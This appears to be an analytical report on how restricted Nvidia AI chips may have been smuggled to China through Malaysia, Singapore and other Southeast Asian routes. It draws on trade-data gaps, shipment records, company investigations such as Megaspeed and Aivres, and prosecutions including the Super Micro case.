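The surge shows that Taiwanese exporters declared far more computing hardware for Malaysia, most of it too expensive to be laptops, but not how many machines contained restricted chips, whether they stayed in Malaysia or who used them. One large customer can account for much of a country's total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks.

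Chinese customers can also use servers that stay in Malaysia, which would appear in trade statistics as ordinary imports. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on servers with Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report.

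### Malaysia's exports against China's imports

China's import figures might include servers smuggled through Malaysia. Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compared the two countries' records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

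China recorded more than six times as much in imports from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded in exports to China. Diverted chips should produce this pattern when the exporter hides them and the Chinese buyer declares them accurately. Freight and insurance at 1% would account for only $6 million of the $3.2 billion difference. Shipping delays are an unlikely cause because, when trade is growing, they make the importing country's figures too low.

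A seizure in October 2026 shows how servers could leave Malaysia without being counted in its server exports. Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips that had been falsely declared as electric components and was bound for another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The authorities suspect a breach of export controls. If such a shipment reached China and the buyer declared it as servers, China would record an import with no matching Malaysian export.

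Lawful trade could also explain part of the $3.2 billion. Suppose a factory in Johor sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, without knowing that the distributor will resell them to China. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, but China records imports by country of origin, so it records an import from Malaysia. The same could happen with servers containing Nvidia's H20, which needed no US licence for China until April 2025. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before then, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so even if only a modest share were assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong, there would be a large gap between the two countries' figures.

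Data on Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would help test this explanation. The average price of the machines China recorded would also help, since an ordinary server costs thousands of dollars and an AI server hundreds of thousands. But price would not distinguish a smuggled H100 server from a legal H20 server.

A gap that widened after July 2025 would be stronger evidence of smuggling than one that had been steady since early 2024. Until July 2025, exporters needed no Malaysian permit to send AI servers abroad, so they had less reason to deceive Malaysian customs. They still had some reason, because American law already applied and an honest declaration could have become evidence against them.

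Even if smuggling accounts for the entire gap, most of the hardware Taiwan sent to Malaysia did not reach China this way. TrendForce's figures for 2024 and the first four months of 2025 total $11.3 billion. The gap equals 28% of that, but it covers eight more months of trade than those figures do, so the true proportion would be lower. Smuggling through Malaysia could still be larger than the gap, because some Chinese importers may have declared servers under another code or named another country of origin.

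The largest American prosecution involves an alleged $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI takes to contain about 80,000 chips. At that price per chip, the Malaysian gap would represent about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI had made an earlier estimate, in April 2026, from indictments and press investigations instead of trade data. It estimated that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. The gap would be about a fifth of the central estimate. The two results are compatible, but the range is too wide for one to confirm the other.

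### Other routes and the problem of origin

Juniewicz's comparison appears to be the only published one for servers on the main routes through Southeast Asia and Hong Kong.

| Route | Exporting country's figure | Importing country's figure | Result or main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Malaysia | $4.88 billion in 2024; $6.45 billion in January–April 2025 | Not yet compared | Nobody has stated the code for the Taiwanese totals, and Malaysia withholds some tariff codes |
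| Malaysia to China | $0.6 billion in 2024–25 | $3.8 billion in 2024–25 | China recorded $3.2 billion more |
| Singapore to China | Not yet compared | Not yet compared | China should attribute Singapore's re-exports to the country that made the goods |
| Thailand to China | Not yet compared | Not yet compared | The same problem of origin, and AI servers share codes with ordinary ones |
| Hong Kong to China | Not yet compared | Not yet compared | Re-exports dominate the trade, and large stocks of chips are waiting in Hong Kong |

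Because China records imports by country of origin, a gap between its figures and Singapore's can come from lawful trade. If a company in Singapore lawfully re-exports a Taiwanese server to China, Singapore records an export to China, but China records an import from Taiwan. If a smuggler sends the same server to China but tells Singapore customs that it is going to Malaysia, neither country records any trade between Singapore and China, so there is no gap. More smuggling on this route could therefore make the two countries' figures agree better.

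Under the same practice, a Taiwanese server that only passed through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese. So either Malaysian factories built the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded from Malaysia, or Chinese importers named the wrong origin. An importer might do so to match a false invoice, or by mistake, as some Chinese customs officers apparently did with Hong Kong's re-exports in the 1990s.

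Researchers could instead compare all the imports that China records as Taiwanese servers with Taiwan's own exports to China and Hong Kong. Servers that reached China through any other country would then appear as an excess in China's figures. The researchers would still have to subtract lawful re-exports, but most countries do not report the origin of the goods they re-export.

Chips stored in Hong Kong will distort any comparison of trade figures for 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were there awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had admitted some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. At $25,000 each, the stored chips would be worth $15 billion, nearly five times the Malaysian gap. An analyst who compared other countries' exports to China and Hong Kong with mainland China's imports would find these chips missing,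 even though they were still in Hong Kong. Beijing's restrictions also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide H200s from Chinese customs, which makes China's import figures less trustworthy than they were in 2024.

Customs totals are better for estimating where most AI chips are than for finding the missing ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that combines customs records with domestic production data. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). An error of a few billion dollars would hardly change the US share, but it could seriously distort the figure for a country the size of Malaysia.

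### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Nvidia's revenue figures led to suspicion of Singapore. Before the controls, about 22% of Nvidia's revenue came from China. By 2025 that share had fallen to 13%, while sales to Singapore had more than doubled and made up nearly 18% of the total, Beven reported. Singapore had become Nvidia's second-largest market, after the United States, although it had few end users. In January 2025 American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter that called for strict licensing requirements for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China.

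The next month Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. The rest of the revenue billed there involved no shipment into the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

For every $100 Nvidia earned, it billed nearly $18 to customers in Singapore, but less than $1 worth of goods arrived there. At least 94% of the sales billed to Singapore were therefore for goods that went elsewhere. This is consistent with Beven's figure that Singapore received fewer than 2% of the chips sold there, since 2% of $18 is 36 cents, which is also less than $1.

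Nvidia attributed revenue to the place where it billed the customer, whereas customs offices record the movement of goods. Suppose an American cloud company's purchasing office in Singapore buys $100 million of Nvidia hardware and has it flown from Taiwan to a data centre in Johor. Nvidia reports $100 million of revenue from Singapore. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, Malaysia records an import from Taiwan, and Singapore records nothing. The difference between Nvidia's Singaporean revenue and Singapore's imports is therefore not a mirror gap.

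Comparing Malaysia's imports with Nvidia's revenue does not establish what share of Nvidia's chips went to Malaysia. TrendForce relayed a calculation that Malaysia's $5.33 billion of imports from February to April 2025 equalled about an eighth of the revenue Nvidia projected for the quarter. But the price of a server includes other companies' components and the builder's margin, and Nvidia may have billed for the chips in another country or an earlier quarter.

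Nvidia says that many customers buy through Singapore and ship to permitted destinations, but its revenue figures do not identify those destinations. Export declarations in Taiwan and the United States show where the goods went, provided that the exporters told the truth.

The small quantity that did enter Singapore may not all have stayed there. In February 2025 Singaporean police arrested three men over the sale of $390 million of servers with Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that the servers went to Singaporean companies, which re-exported them to Malaysia. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies in the wider case, and the charges remain unproven. Even if Singapore's and Malaysia's figures for these servers match, finding out where the servers went next would require the records of individual shipments.

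## What have individual shipment records revealed?

Investigators have traced AI chips through shipment records, which name the parties to each consignment. Some search the records for a chip's name to see who shipped it. These searches have found about $13 million of restricted chips on their way to China. Others list everything sent or received by a company they already suspect. They have found billions of dollars of hardware on its way to Southeast Asia, though many of those shipments were probably lawful.

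### Where the records come from

Commercial databases such as ImportGenius and Panjiva gather shipment records from many countries and sell access to them. They began with American ship manifests, which the law makes public. Each manifest entry lists the shipper, the consignee, the ports, and the cargo's weight and description, but not its price. Companies can ask US customs to withhold their names. In 2020, in a case brought by data companies, a federal appeals court ruled that the law does not require customs to release aircraft manifests. Most AI servers travel by air, so they are missing from American manifest data.

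For other countries, the databases rely on what customs authorities publish or what local suppliers can obtain. Records from India and Vietnam are widely available. Many come from customs declarations instead of manifests, so they cover air cargo and include values and HS codes. Vendors seldom explain exactly how they got them. In 2022 India made it an offence to publish the value or quantity of a particular consignment without legal authority, yet Indian records remain on sale. Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China generally keep their records confidential. An analyst can sometimes see their trade in a partner country's records, because a Vietnamese import record names the Taiwanese or Singaporean seller. But a shipment from Singapore to Hong Kong may not appear in any database.

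An analyst searching product descriptions might try "H100" or "HGX", Nvidia's name for a board that carries several chips. Server model numbers are also worth trying, because an exporter may write only "SYS-821GE-TNHR", a Super Micro machine that holds eight Nvidia chips. The results need checking by hand, because other manufacturers also use "A100" as a model number and a cooling kit "for H100" contains no chip. The declared price is usually enough to tell such products from Nvidia chips.

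Searching by company avoids vague descriptions, since it returns every consignment whatever the exporter called the goods. The analyst then looks up the trading partners in company registers to find their owners and directors. Addresses help when a company changes its name or trades through several subsidiaries. But a shared address can mislead, especially in Hong Kong, where thousands of unrelated companies register at the offices of the firms that do their paperwork.

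### Shipments that name the chip

AEOW/INPACT (2025), a group of open-source investigators, searched export records and found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. Some left from Vietnam. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent consignments of 8 and 16 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. According to a press article INPACT found, Elb is a purchasing subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. The Vietnamese company was linked to the Etron group's website.

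This is fairly strong evidence, because the customs entries listed the chip and both parties, and other sources connected both parties to one Chinese manufacturer. The controls also cover Hong Kong, so the exporter needed an American licence, which BIS was refusing by default. The records do not show whether Etron had one. The entries may have been truthful, because Vietnamese customs does not enforce American export law and an exporter there had little immediate reason to hide an A100.

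The other trail ran through Malaysia. In February and March 2025, United Despatch Agent, a Malaysian logistics firm, exported two consignments to China on Malaysia Airlines. One was labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and the other "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". Nvidia uses the GeForce brand for gaming cards, and there is no GeForce H100.

INPACT suspects that someone chose this label to disguise restricted chips, although the label named the H100 and so would have hidden little. A clerk who assumed that every Nvidia card was a GeForce could also have written it by mistake. The goods might even have been gaming cards that a seller was passing off as H100s. The unit price would help distinguish these explanations, because an H100 costs many times as much as most gaming cards.

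The number of chips is uncertain too. INPACT took the "baseboard" to be a single A100 card, but the word usually refers to the board that carries four or eight of them.

United Despatch Agent appears to have acted only as the freight forwarder, and INPACT could not identify the supplier. It also found little about the buyer, Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, beyond an address in Chengdu's high-tech zone. INPACT suggested that the chips might have gone to Huawei's AI computing centre in the same zone, but the shared location is very weak evidence for that.

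INPACT also looked for the source of the chips. In 2024 several Malaysian companies imported A100s from Beehive Tech Solutions in Mumbai, and Indian companies had bought A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch, with delivery from Taiwan. Nothing connects those A100s to the ones that went to Chengdu. Without serial numbers, analysts can use only model, quantity and date to match chips entering a country with chips leaving it. C4ADS faced the same difficulty in 2024 while working with The New York Times. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and that also sent similar hardware to Beijing. C4ADS could not tell from the records whether they were the same servers.

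The largest published search of this kind is *Covert Compute* (September 2026), in which C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips from 2023 to 2025. The shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server. Adding C4ADS's total to INPACT's could count some shipments twice, because the routes and dates overlap.

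At $300,000 a server, $13.4 million would buy about 45 servers. It equals 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's figures for their server trade. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its results would not have included H100 servers described as "computer parts", or the servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026, which had been declared as electric components.

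The missing shipments are also unlikely to resemble the ones C4ADS found. A search for chip names mostly catches exporters who were careless, did not know the American rules or saw no risk in breaking them. An organised smuggler with a large order has good reason to describe the goods as something else. The search also favours countries whose records are for sale. Vietnam and India may appear in the results partly because analysts can buy their records, and Singapore's absence is not evidence that it is a minor route.

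The $13.4 million cannot be reliably scaled up to an estimate of all smuggling, because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips travel on routes with searchable records, or how often exporters name the chip in those records. Invented proportions show how much the estimate could vary. If a quarter of smuggled chips travelled on such routes and exporters named the chip in one of every 20 of those shipments, the search would have caught 1.25% of the trade, and the total would be about $1.1 billion. If exporters named the chip in only one of every 100, the total would be about $5.4 billion.

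### Records inside China

C4ADS also looked for chips that had already arrived. In public contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, it found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips (*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026). The chips cost 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. Buyers often included them in large orders with many other products, and many of the sellers were regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform.

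These contracts are better evidence that a restricted chip reached a Chinese user than a customs entry is, but they do not show how or when it crossed the border. A reseller could have been selling stock it had imported before the controls covered the A100 and A800, though that becomes less likely each year. Another C4ADS example, a Shanghai Maritime University request for two A800s and ten gaming cards, was a tender that the university had not yet awarded.

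Invoices from China's tax administration show that Sharetronic Data Technology, a company that sells and rents out AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. That is almost seven times the value of all 50 shipments that C4ADS found. Bloomberg, which found the invoices, could not tell which chips the servers contained or where they came from, but every possible configuration needed an American licence. The price of about $300,000 per server was in line with that of AI servers.

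### Aivres and Inspur

In 2023 BIS put Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American goods. Inspur then renamed its Californian business Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's account of a New York Times investigation. The Times and ImportGenius analysed trade records and found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, the generation that followed the H100 and H200.

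The American government does not publish export records that name companies, so the entries probably came from the countries that imported the servers. Asia Times reported that The Times found the machines ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Shipping records alone would not have established that, and the reporters also read corporate documents and supply contracts and visited several sites.

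Aivres itself was not on the Entity List. Asia Times calls it a subsidiary of Inspur, but according to PC Gamer, citing The Wall Street Journal, Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent company. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own at least half of, but a one-third stake would be too small to bring Aivres under it. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Also, a sale from Nvidia to a company in California does not itself send chips out of the United States.

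Whether Aivres needed a licence for its own exports depended mainly on who received the servers. The table shows how the rules treated each step before and after BIS changed them on 19 November 2026.

| Step | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in California | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Aivres sends servers to an Indonesian-owned company in Indonesia | No licence needed, provided that the servers were not bound for China | Licence needed |
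| Aivres sends servers to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed since November 2023 | Licence needed |
| A Chinese company rents servers in Indonesia over the internet | No licence needed, apart from some military uses | Supplier needs a licence to send servers to a data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power this way |
| The buyer sends the servers on to China | Licence needed, and usually refused | Licence needed, and usually refused |

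Aivres could therefore have legally sold, under American law, billions of dollars of servers for Chinese customers to use. It would have broken the law if it had knowingly supplied a Chinese-owned buyer without a licence, or had known that servers would go on to China. It would also have needed a licence if Inspur itself had been the buyer or end user. The published totals combine all these kinds of shipments, so the $5.6 billion is not an estimate of smuggling.

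Even a complete list of consignees would leave the legal position of some shipments unclear, because a customs record names the importing company but not its ultimate parent. Fulcrum points out that many Chinese technology companies own their subsidiaries through several layers of holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, which publish little about ownership. *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that US authorities were investigating the case.

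Other companies have used similar arrangements. CBS News found that several Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### The Indosat servers

Aivres sold 32 Nvidia GB200 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million, PC Gamer reported. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Lawyers described the arrangement as completely legal at the time, according to Tom's Hardware.

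An accurate Indonesian import record for these racks would name Aivres as the seller and Indosat as the buyer, and value the goods at about $3 million a rack. The chips went to Indosat and stayed in Indonesia, so a customs officer who opened the crates, or an inspector who later counted the racks, would have found nothing wrong. INF Tech's name would appear only in its contract with Indosat, and perhaps in the data centre's login records. PC Gamer wrote that the chips had "made their way to China", but they were only used remotely from there.

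The same deal would now need a licence because the November 2026 rule covers Indonesia and Indosat has no American parent. It would probably also need one for exceeding the new limit on computing power for Chinese companies. Even if each Blackwell chip counted as only one H100, 2,304 of them would be about three times the threshold.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tells data centres and chip exporters to check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance or Alibaba might therefore be able to rent servers to recommend videos or products but not to train a large language model, though the import record would be the same for either use.

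### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was once the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. It took its present name in 2023 and became a Singapore-based cloud company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company. Tom's Hardware identified the seller as Aivres, so the totals for Aivres and Megaspeed include some of the same servers.

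Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware, worth up to $4.8 billion, included more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that these imports did not match what was running in Megaspeed's known data centres, as Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) relayed. Press accounts put the number of chips catalogued on site at about 86,000. The calculation is simple:

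136,000 imported − 86,000 on site = 50,000 unaccounted for

The shortfall is 37% of the chips. At Megaspeed's average price per chip, those chips would be worth about $1.7 billion, and at eight per server they would fill 6,250 servers. The shortfall is more useful to an investigator than a gap between two countries' trade figures because it concerns one company, which should be able to say where its servers are.

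Some of the 50,000 chips may have been in warehouses or in transit. Large data centres take months to fit out, and a buyer that expects shortages or new restrictions may order early. Other chips may have been in data centres that nobody visited. Megaspeed rents space from other companies, and at least one of them, a business owned by Bain Capital, has removed it as a tenant. Servers that had to leave one building might have been missing from a count at the next.

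Megaspeed could also have sold some chips. Before November 2026, it needed no licence to resell them to a Thai or Malaysian buyer that had no Chinese parent company and did not intend to send them to China. Delivery notes and the buyer's import records should confirm any such sales.

The import count may also be too high. If Megaspeed brought a server into Singapore and then moved it to Malaysia, an analyst who added the two countries' import records would count its chips twice. Counting both faulty boards and their replacements could also inflate the total. But double counting could explain the whole shortfall only if 50,000 of the 136,000 recorded chips were repeats, which seems high for a company that sent much of its hardware straight to data centres. A combination of causes is more plausible. If 10% of the recorded chips were duplicates and another 15,000 were in storage, about 21,000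 would still be missing.

The legality of the sales also depends on who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was in China, unlicensed sales to the company after November 2023 would have been illegal even if all 136,000 chips were still in Malaysia and Indonesia. C4ADS traced a network of owners that may have ties to China, but did not establish who ultimately controls the company.

Company registers may also give an incomplete picture of who runs Megaspeed. Alice Huang left the company on 10 November 2023, according to filings reported in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026). But American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as its chief executive when they inspected the company in June 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

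Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it complies with the law. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would make a complete inventory of its chips and check its compliance with export controls. It also said it had cooperated with BIS inspections. Nvidia has described its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary business and says its board is reviewing related issues.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes reported that, as of 1 December 2026, the authorities had not established any violation.

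On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. ChinaTechNews reported that one of them was an Alibaba subsidiary. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Exporters now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

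A few days later, TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) described filings that place Blackwell servers in a data centre tied to Megaspeed's founder. If the filings are accurate, restricted servers somehow reached China. To show that the servers contained Megaspeed's missing chips, investigators would have to match the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records.

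Singapore's home affairs ministry said that a police probe of Huang had found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported that the authorities also said they had received only limited help from their American counterparts in 2025. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reported that Singapore's investigation of the company was still open on 24 November 2026.

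Malaysia's position changed within days. On 10 November the trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. On 13 November the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips Speedmatrix imported. It added that its visits to the company's data centres were routine and had not cleared Speedmatrix of wrongdoing (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

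Unlike outside researchers, Malaysian customs can read the original declarations for every shipment that left the country. It can look for exports by Speedmatrix and compare them with the permits that Malaysia has required since July 2025. Chips that left before then would have no permit to check. If someone exported the servers in another company's name and declared them as electric components, a search for Speedmatrix or for Nvidia chips would miss them.

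## Which routes through Southeast Asia have prosecutors documented?

Customs records usually trace goods only as far as the company that took delivery. Prosecutors can follow them further because they can obtain messages and bank records showing who ordered the goods and who paid. The table lists the main cases since 2025 in which American, Singaporean, Taiwanese or Malaysian authorities have described a route. Everything in it is an allegation, apart from one guilty plea.

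| Case | Dates of conduct | Goods and value | Route | Charges | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro insiders (US) | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which went to China in spring 2025 | US – Taiwan – Southeast Asia – China | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty and one defendant yet to appear (October 2026) |
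| ALX Solutions (US) | October 2022–July 2025 | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | US – Singapore or Malaysia – China | Violating export controls | Two people charged; no outcome reported (June 2026) |
| Janford Realtor (US) | September 2023–November 2025 | 400 A100s; police stopped two later consignments | US – Malaysia and Thailand – China | Export-control offences, smuggling and money laundering | Four people charged (November 2025) |
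| Earthmade Computer (US) | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million of servers | US – Malaysia and Singapore – China | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money | Owner under arrest and charged (October 2026) |
| Aperia and others (Singapore) | November 2023–February 2025 | $390 million of servers in the first charges; 917 servers in the latest | Singapore – Malaysia – unknown | Fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering | Five people and six companies charged; no verdict (November 2026) |
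| B300 servers (Taiwan) | Before August 2026 | 130 servers, 74 of which reached China | Taiwan – Indonesia – China, and two other routes | Illegal export | Eight or nine people charged (August 2026) |
| Airport seizures (Malaysia) | June and October 2026 | 102 servers worth about $25 million | One Asian country – Malaysia – another Asian country | None yet | No arrests in the October case (October 2026) |

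The Janford entry is more than a year old, so some of those defendants may have entered pleas since.

### Super Micro and "Company-1"

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers made by Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. In the indictment, prosecutors identified the buyer only as "Company-1", a business in Southeast Asia.

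The server orders began with brokers who had customers in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of Company-1 to order the servers as if for Company-1's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China without an American licence.

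Company-1, Super Micro's customer of record, also paid for the goods. The money passed through banks in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. The Chinese customers presumably paid Company-1 in turn, but Super Micro's accounts department would have seen only payments from a Southeast Asian buyer for goods delivered in Southeast Asia.

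Most of the shipping papers for the first two legs could have been accurate, because Super Micro held the servers in Taiwan and Company-1 did take delivery. The false claim was that Company-1 would use the servers. The trade figures of the United States, Taiwan and Company-1's country could therefore have matched until the servers left for China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, and some of those servers may not have reached China. The firmest figure for diversion covers late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the two-year total, allegedly went there. At $300,000 each, that would be 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips.

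The haste may have been a rush to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Taiwan's exports of computing hardware to Malaysia also reached a record in April 2025, but any link to this case is uncertain because Company-1 could have been in any of several countries. Even if it was in Malaysia, $510 million is less than a fifth of the $2.74 billion that Taiwan reportedly exported there in April alone.

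As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff paused shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying, and that Sun and others set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. They accuse the group of hiding the real servers' departure from Southeast Asia and faking evidence that they were still there.

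Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, one more than in the original indictment. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists three conspiracies, to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the country. The fourth count was obstruction of justice, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027.

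Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

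Sun's plea is strong evidence that the route existed, since it is an admission by someone who allegedly worked on it. The plea doesn't establish what Liaw knew, and no court has yet tested the $2.5 billion figure.

### Small exporters in California and Florida

In the other three American cases, small companies allegedly exported the hardware themselves. They allegedly knew it would go on to China, so they needed a licence even to ship it to Southeast Asia.

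In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals who ran **ALX Solutions**, a company in El Monte, near Los Angeles. They had founded it shortly after the first controls took effect in October 2022. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) values the chips that allegedly reached China at tens of millions of dollars.

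According to the American complaint, ALX made at least 21 shipments to shipping companies and freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Forwarders don't use the chips themselves, so a forwarder's name on an export filing shows little beyond where the goods changed hands. Honest exporters also use forwarders, so the 21 shipments alone would not prove diversion.

The forwarders did not appear to have paid for the goods. ALX instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. If that company was the real buyer of restricted chips, ALX needed a licence even for chips that stayed in Singapore, because the November 2023 rule on Chinese-owned buyers already applied.

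**Earthmade Computer**, in the City of Industry, also near Los Angeles, allegedly worked on a larger scale. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the arrest of Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and had them re-exported to China. They allegedly submitted documents that named permitted users and destinations.

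In one order, Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. American export records would not have shown that last leg of the route.

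Each server cost about $281,000, which is typical for a machine with eight AI chips. At that price, $300 million would have bought nearly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips.

Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge customers for moving goods rather than paying suppliers for them. The most likely explanation is that they were passing on money from the real buyers, though a shipping company could also have a trading business. If it all went to servers at $281,000 each, the money would buy about 625, more than half of the alleged total.

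The identity of the final buyers is less clear. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. Kovar's account of the indictment mentions only a "China-based buyer" for the 27 servers.

In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using Janford Realtor, in Tampa, Florida, as a front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real customer. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a property deal. Two of the defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled it. Brian Raymond's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was living in Tampa on a student visa.

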